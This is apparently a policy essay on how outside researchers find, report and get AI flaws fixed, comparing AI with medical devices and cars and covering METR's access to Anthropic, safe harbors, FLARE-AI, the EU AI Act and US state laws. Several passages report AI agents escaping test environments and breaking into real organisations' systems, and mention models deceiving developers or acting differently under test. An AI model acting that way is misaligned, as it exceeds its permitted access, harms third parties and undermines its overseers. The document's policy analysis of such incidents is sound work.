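That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff got desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them. It compared the team to bank examiners who work inside the banks they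 oversee. The comparison is generous, since bank examiners work for a public authority and do not need the bank's invitation.

The first results of this access came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which important evidence was missing. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of the case, whereas the owner of a Symbiq pump could in principle repeat what Rios had done.

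Invited access can also uncover things that no customer could find. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a batch the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might have missed the fourth incident if it had not had to prepare the files for an outsider.

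### Terms of service and the law

Most researchers are not invited to test models and must work under a company's ordinary terms of service. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. A year later, few had done so, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). Some companies paid for reports of security flaws, but the leading companies' terms still prohibited safety research. A researcher who tried to get a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, in order to report the problem, risked a ban or a lawsuit. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for a safe harbor from such penalties in an open letter in March 2024.

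Much of the legal difficulty came from the difference between safety and security. Security researchers had won a copyright exemption and a promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute good-faith work, but both concerned security flaws. A chatbot that gives racist answers to job applicants does not obviously have a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the reporting platform HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance.

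Klyman and colleagues also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption covering research on AI safety and trustworthiness. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the idea. The Office refused in October 2024. It accepted that the research was important but concluded that the main obstacles came from companies' control over their platforms, not from the ban on breaking digital locks.

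That reasoning is hard to fault. Someone who types an unusual prompt into a chatbot may not be bypassing a digital lock, and no copyright exemption could force a company to reopen an account. The researchers had said an exemption would not be enough, because they might still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They can apply again in the next round of exemptions, due in 2027, but the outcome will matter less to them than it did to people who tested cars.

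A company's own promise can deal with more of the problem. In 2026 HackerOne introduced a safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt and advertise on their profiles. Companies that adopt it commit to take no legal action over authorised research and to support the researcher if somebody else sues. The safe harbor covers research into safety and unexpected behaviour as well as security. But adoption is voluntary, so researchers have no protection from companies that have not joined.

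In its disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic tells researchers to do only what is necessary to prove that a vulnerability exists, and not to reveal it to anyone else without notice from the company. In the same policy, Anthropic supports their right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. But if the notice never came, a researcher might have to stay silent indefinitely, as under GM's 2016 terms.

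No company can promise protection from the criminal law on child sexual abuse images. Researchers need to know whether an image model will produce such images, but making, possessing or submitting one as evidence may be a crime. In November 2025 the British government announced a change to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child protection groups to test models for this. Only the organisations it chose would be covered, so an independent researcher who ran the same test would still risk prosecution.

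### Companies' reasons for the limits

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict testing. A researcher looking for dangerous answers sends the same prompts as a criminal, so a company monitoring for misuse may be unable to tell them apart. A published method for bypassing a model's safeguards also helps anyone who wants to misuse the model.

Klyman and colleagues replied that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will look for the same flaws and will not report them. They added that a safe harbor would protect only people who followed strict rules. The first argument is weaker than the second, because testing can add risk if a researcher publishes a method before the company can block it, or if the model's answers contain dangerous instructions. Rules on what to test and when to publish can reduce that risk, as they did for medical devices. Companies could also register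 researchers in advance to help distinguish testers from criminals.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold logs, since they contain what users typed, often about their health or work. It is a much weaker reason to stop researchers from testing a model with their own prompts. Commercial secrecy is harder to assess. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as computing and training details, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give this information to trusted evaluators. But outsiders cannot check whether a particular redaction protects the public or only the company's lead over its competitors.

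Some companies' lawyers saw no advantage in taking on a legal risk. Several companies told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government made them.

### Which flaws companies accept

A researcher who finds a flaw then needs somebody who will accept the report. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 96 (36%) had no channel for reports, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI in their policies.

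Those that did mention it were much readier to accept some flaws than others:

| Kind of flaw | What it means | How often policies accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Someone copies a model by questioning it many times | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | Small changes to an input make the model misread it | 80% |
| Prompt injection | Hidden instructions, for instance in a web page, make the model act against its user | 71% |
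| Harmful output | The model produces abusive or dangerous content | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | A user gets the model to ignore its safety rules | 27% |
| Hallucination | The model presents something false as fact | 17% |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems or threaten their own property. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 reported incidents involving these companies and found that most incidents concerned harmful content, which the policies often exclude. Some exclusions are practical, because a company that paid for every report of a false statement by a chatbot would receive too many claims to handle. But it could accept such reports without paying for them, or pay only for those that show a serious and repeated problem.

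In the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the US Congress ordered the Department of Defense to set up a bounty programme for AI models used in its work, but likewise limited it to security vulnerabilities.

### Why a shared flaw needs a coordinator

When researchers found security flaws in Bluetooth software used by several car brands, they could report them to OpenSynergy, the supplier that made the software. A trick that works on one AI model often works on others, but because companies train their models separately, no single supplier can fix them all. The researcher has to tell each company, and each company has to find its own fix.

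This also complicates the timing of publication. If one company repairs its model in a week and the researcher then publishes, users of every other affected model are exposed. The first company has little reason to warn its competitors. Many other businesses build products on these models, often without saying which one, so the researcher may be unable to tell who is affected.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for reporting flaws in AI systems. Researchers would fill in a standard report with the system, the time, the steps for reproducing the flaw and the policy it breaches. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to everyone affected, including developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would also set a date for telling the public and handle requests for more time.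 Companies would promise researchers legal protection and offer rewards for safety flaws as well as security flaws.

Some of the same people then built part of the system. For FLARE-AI, published in June 2026, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of them from AI developers. They found five recurring problems:

- Researchers often did not know that a reporting channel existed, or which one to use.
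- The systems disagreed about which flaws they covered and how to classify them.
- Their forms asked for very different amounts of information, from seven fields to 53, and often left out what developers needed.
- The organisations that received reports rarely passed them on.
- Few systems warned researchers about material that is illegal to possess, such as child abuse images.

Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. The study found little evidence that developers published reports or shared them with competitors.

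FLARE-AI is a free online form meant to solve these problems. Users first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs them to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. Otherwise, their answers determine which further questions appear. Researchers must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. They can download the finished report or have the system send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The system does not keep a copy by default, which reduces the risk that attackers will steal a collection of unrepaired flaws.

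The experts included security researchers who tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, and the designers changed it in response. There is no evidence yet that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. It can deliver one report to ten companies, but it cannot do the rest of a coordinator's job, such as getting them to agree on a publication date or deciding whether one of them should get another month.

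Existing bodies could take on that work. CERT/CC has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities for decades and helped design FLARE-AI. Both CERT/CC and CISA have begun to handle AI vulnerabilities, but AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to know about them. Longpre and colleagues concluded that, compared with software, "flaw reporting for AI is decades behind".

### Proving a flaw and proving a repair

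If a pump accepts commands without a password, an engineer can confirm it in minutes, require a password and check that the pump rejects commands without it. Some AI flaws are nearly as simple to confirm and fix. If a hidden instruction makes an AI assistant send a customer's files to a stranger, the company can see what happened and remove the assistant's permission to send files.

Other flaws are harder to reproduce because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. If a prompt gets a dangerous answer once in 100 tries on average, an engineer who tries it 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing the problem, and may reply in good faith that the report is wrong. Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that reports state how often the bad answers appear.

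The same arithmetic makes a repair hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below 1%, the company would need about 300 tries in a row without a dangerous answer. If users then sent that prompt a million times, a rate just under 1% would still produce almost 10,000 dangerous answers. The test would also cover only one wording, and a user might get the same answer by rephrasing the request, translating it or spreading it over several messages.

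Chance also played a part in the attack on GM's cars, whose phone system accepted a wrong answer about once in every 256 tries, but the engineers could find the mistake in the code and correct it. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and usually nobody can identify the ones that caused a bad answer. The company can retrain the model or add a filter that blocks suspicious requests. Either change may also block harmless requests, so the company has to decide how much usefulness to give up to make bad answers less frequent.

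Nobody has settled what rate would be low enough. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) pointed out in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testers have not agreed on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Methods are least settled for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

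Even evaluators with deep access have to interpret vague standards. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Medical device reviewers also have to interpret a vague phrase, "reasonable assurance", but they can ask whether a pump rejects a forged command and expect a clear answer.

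## AI, 2023 to 2026: who has the power to act on an outside finding

A researcher who gets a convincing report to the right person still needs someone who can make the company respond. With pumps and cars, a regulator always had power over sale or recall. The FDA or a vehicle authority already has the same power when AI is part of a heart monitor or a car, but most governments let developers release general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, without seeking permission. The main exception is China, where developers must register public chatbots and assess their security first.

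### AI inside medical devices and cars

By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, many of which help doctors read scans. These devices go through the same premarket routes as others, and Section 524B applies to any that count as cyber devices. If a researcher found that a small change to an image made such a device miss a tumour, the maker's disclosure plan should cover the report, and the FDA could press for a recall.

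AI software raises one new problem, because makers often want to retrain it after it goes on sale. In the same December 2022 law that created Section 524B, Congress let the FDA approve a maker's plan for future changes. The plan describes what the maker expects to change and how it will test each version. Changes that stay within the approved plan need no new submission.

Vehicle rules treat retraining similarly. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a document on AI in car safety systems, these systems do not learn on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which the maker must validate again and distribute under UN Regulation No. 156. China has also written a compulsory standard for automated driving, which applies to new models from July 2027.

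In the United States, NHTSA can use its recall powers on driving software, as it did on the Jeep's radio. In December 2023, after the agency had investigated for more than two years, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Crashes, rather than outside research, had prompted the investigation. Tesla said it disagreed with the agency's analysis, much as Fiat Chrysler had denied that the Jeep had a defect.

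These powers apply only to the regulated product. The FDA regulates a device according to its intended use, so a general chatbot that was never offered for insulin dosing is not normally a medical device, even if it tells someone to take the wrong dose. If a pump maker builds the same model into its app, the pump maker is responsible to the FDA for the result. It can pass requirements on to the model's developer only by contract, as carmakers do with their suppliers.

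The EU has postponed until August 2028 the extra duties it plans for AI inside products that certain EU laws already cover, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### The rules for general-purpose models

Four laws and one voluntary agreement cover the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe and the United States. The five give outsiders very different options.

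| Law or agreement | When it applies | Route for an outsider's finding | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | A formal complaint, if the outsider's business builds on the model; otherwise mostly indirect | Recall of the model, and a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A report of a "critical safety incident" | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
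| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | A report of a "critical safety incident" | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Possibly through the company's auditor | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Possibly through the company's auditor | None |

### The EU's AI Office

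The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against attackers and report serious incidents. The office can demand documents and access to a model, and require corrections. In serious cases, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to Wilson Sonsini. This is similar to the FDA's power over devices already on sale, but the office does not review models before release.

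Some outsiders can formally start this process. A panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026, can alert the office if a majority suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain that the model's developer has broken the rules, but it must give its name (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Employees and other people with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously.

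An independent researcher usually belongs to none of these groups. Anyone can use a general complaints tool for certain AI systems, including those whose developer also made the underlying model. But the tool does not cover breaches of model developers' duties, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A researcher could use it to complain that a chatbot does not tell people they are talking to a machine. If the researcher found that the same chatbot gives a novice usable help with a biological weapon, they could not use the tool to complain that its developer failed to assess that risk.

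The researcher could still write to the office or to a member of the expert panel, but would have no right to a decision. They may also be able to complain to a national authority, which must take complaints from the public into account and can ask the Commission to act when it needs the Commission's help. The Future of Life Institute thinks this might let an individual start a case about a model, though nobody has confirmed that reading of the law.

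The Act's voluntary code of practice may help researchers more. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate against them for good-faith testing. They also agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, so evidence of a breach would probably get its attention.

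The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In September a Commission spokesman said that it could recall a model in an extreme case (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

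But the inquiry that has attracted the most attention did not start with an outside researcher. That summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its Claude models. The EU AI Office asked both companies for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

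Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One difficulty may be that the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, which could leave out a model still in testing.

The AI Office may also struggle to follow up on many reports. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and says even fewer independent people can evaluate them. FDA reviewers had a similar shortage of expertise when Section 524B took effect, but they could keep a product off the market while they asked questions, whereas the AI Office has to examine a model that people are already using.

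### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws require the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. California and New York must also let members of the public report these incidents, according to the statutes as reproduced by Counsel Stack and in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

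The weakness is the definition of an incident. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists four kinds, and three of them require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

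A researcher who shows that a model would help someone build a weapon has found a flaw, but no incident has occurred, so a requirement to report incidents doesn't cover the finding. The FDA's adverse event database had the same gap in 2008. Even the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents might not count as incidents under New York's definition, since nobody is known to have been hurt.

These laws also give the state little power to act on a flaw. New York's attorney general can fine a large developer that fails to report an incident, makes false statements about its framework or does not follow it. Wiley mentions no power to order a repair or take a model off the market. An outside finding would therefore be most useful as evidence that a company had broken its own published promises, which is roughly how the US government's case against Illumina worked. However, a company can reduce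 its legal risk by promising less.

Only the attorney general can enforce the three laws, so a researcher whose report gets no response cannot sue under them (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). In California, the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), although the state will start publishing a summary in 2027. California's law protects some employees who report risks, but not outside evaluators (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). An evaluator who relies on a company for access could lose that access after reporting the company to the state.

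Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, and make recommendations (DLA Piper (2026)). Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary, and send it to the state (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

Illinois's audit system for AI developers is the closest American equivalent to the management system that UN R155 requires of carmakers. In both, the company writes its own processes and an outside party checks them. But a carmaker needs its certificate before it can get a vehicle approved, while an AI developer in Illinois hires its own auditor and can release a model without waiting for the result. An auditor could consider outside research when judging whether the company followed its framework, and the better auditors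 probably will.

Federal action could change this. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois has to identify federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least as strict as its own law, and complying with those can then replace complying with parts of the state law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The accord also commits the companies to making sure their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. It followed a series of such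 incidents, which the companies had disclosed themselves.

In December 2026, AI companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but they set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Trump called the accord morally binding. It has no legal force, and it gives no role to researchers who haven't been invited.

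The accord mentions that Congress might eventually write these measures into law. Parts of the FDA's voluntary guidance similarly became law as Section 524B. But device makers followed the guidance partly because FDA reviewers were reading their applications. No federal official reviews AI models that way before release, so companies risk less if they fall behind on the accord's measures.

An executive order from June 2026 could be more useful to security researchers. It set up a clearinghouse in which federal agencies and companies voluntarily work together to find and fix software vulnerabilities, according to CGTN (2026). An agency that receives vulnerability reports could learn to handle AI flaws too, but the order as described concerns software vulnerabilities, not dangerous behaviour by models.

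### What standards a rule could cite

Two general standards for AI already exist. The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, published that December, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. Both cover how a company should organise its work, as ISO/SAE 21434 does for cars, but neither limits how often a model may give dangerous answers.

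More specific standards are late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until European standards were ready, as Christoph explains. The final law postponed most of those rules to December 2027. In Illinois, audits must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). AI auditors lack the decades-old standards that accountants have, and MultiState notes that the field has about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits require.

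An AI rule can be binding without a matching standard or technical criteria, since UN R155 came before its matching standard and set no technical criteria. But vehicle authorities had been testing cars for decades, while AI regulators have little experience and no set threshold for passing, so they will find it harder to show that a company has failed.

### Gender Shades

Outside research has already changed what AI companies and governments do. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and the test used 1,270 pictures of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate for any system was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies their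 results before publishing.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's system, which the first study had not covered, had a 31% error rate for the same group. This is good but not conclusive evidence that naming a company makes it act, because nobody knows how Amazon's system had performed a year earlier.

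The effect on policy is harder to measure. In May 2019 San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition, but Congress passed no national rule. In December 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that many made more false matches for some racial groups than for others. This mattered because police use face recognition to identify people, a use *Gender Shades* had not tested. In June 2020 IBM left the business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least for a time. These decisions came within weeks of the murder of George Floyd, so the protests that followed probably explain why the companies acted then, and the research probably explains why they chose face recognition.

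### AI-generated images of child abuse

In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, reported that users of a dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged almost 3,000 to be illegal. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would become a crime to possess, make or distribute AI tools designed to produce child abuse images, with up to five years in prison.

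In December 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University looked for child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image models. To avoid viewing illegal pictures, he compared digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, and child protection organisations confirmed about 1,000 matches. LAION, the German nonprofit that ran the list, withdrew it within days without a regulator having to order it, and released a cleaned version the following August. However, people who had already downloaded the list or trained a model on it could keep using what they had.

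The table marks both cases against the conditions that seemed to matter for devices and cars. As before, the marks are judgements.

| Condition | *Gender Shades* | Abuse images |
|---|---|---|
| Finding others can reproduce | Yes | Yes, by authorised bodies |
| Visible danger | Partly | Yes |
| Legal room | Unclear | Only for authorised bodies |
| Trusted body | Later, NIST | Yes |
| Authority with power | Cities only | Yes, under criminal law |
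| Known remedy | Yes, better training data | Partly |
| Allies | Yes | Yes |
| Bill or negotiation | Local only | Yes |
| Outcome | Repairs, local bans | Dataset withdrawn, new offence proposed |

The abuse-image research had the easier path because possessing such images was already a crime and hardly anyone would defend making them. *Gender Shades* had no national authority behind it and led to repairs but no national rule, like the early pump research. Both cases are successes, so a fair comparison would also include AI findings that companies ignored. Neither research team needed access to the inside of a hosted model, but someone who suspects that a model behaves differently when it detects a test would need much more access.

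### How far the comparison with devices and cars holds

One objection to comparing AI with medical devices and vehicles is that AI models can change much faster than regulators write rules. Fifteen years passed between the first attack on a defibrillator and Section 524B, and WP.29 took more than four years to turn its first papers into UN R155. An AI developer can replace its models many times in either period. This is a strong argument against a rule that names particular tests or safeguards. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to accept reports, investigate them and repair serious flaws in a reasonable time, because that duty applies equally well to new models.

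AI can also do harm that no single victim notices. A hiring system that slightly favours one group affects thousands of applicants who may never find out, whereas a pump that delivers a fatal dose kills a particular patient. Jay Radcliffe could demonstrate the problem on stage with his own pump, but nobody can demonstrate a small statistical bias that way. *Gender Shades* showed that a good measurement can partly make up for the lack of such a demonstration. The American state laws do not help, because their thresholds exclude nearly all harm of this kind.

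General-purpose AI models have no fixed intended use, which is a more serious difficulty. The FDA can ask whether an insulin pump is safe for delivering insulin, but people can use an AI model to write a poem, a legal contract or a computer virus. Longpre and colleagues note that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in ways its developers did not foresee. This range of uses makes approval before sale harder to design, but outside testing more valuable. Operating systems have no fixed use either, and their makers have handled outside reports of flaws for decades.

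The comparison therefore works best for AI flaws that, like ordinary vulnerabilities, an engineer can reproduce and repair. It is weakest for the danger that a future model might escape its developer's control, because researchers cannot fully demonstrate that in advance.

Rivalry between countries is the most influential objection in Washington. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN. No government thought it would lose a strategic advantage by securing insulin pumps. Cars are a closer comparison. China took part in the UN drafting and then wrote its own similar standard, while the United States restricted Chinese technology in its cars. Rivals can therefore adopt much the same security rules without trusting each other.

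Carmakers accepted UN R155 largely because they wanted to sell in Europe and Japan. AI developers also want European customers, and several have signed the EU's code. But a developer can keep its strongest model for its own use, and rules that depend on sale may not apply to it. An unsold model can still harm outsiders, unlike a prototype car that never leaves the factory. The AI agents that worried EU officials in 2026 had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.
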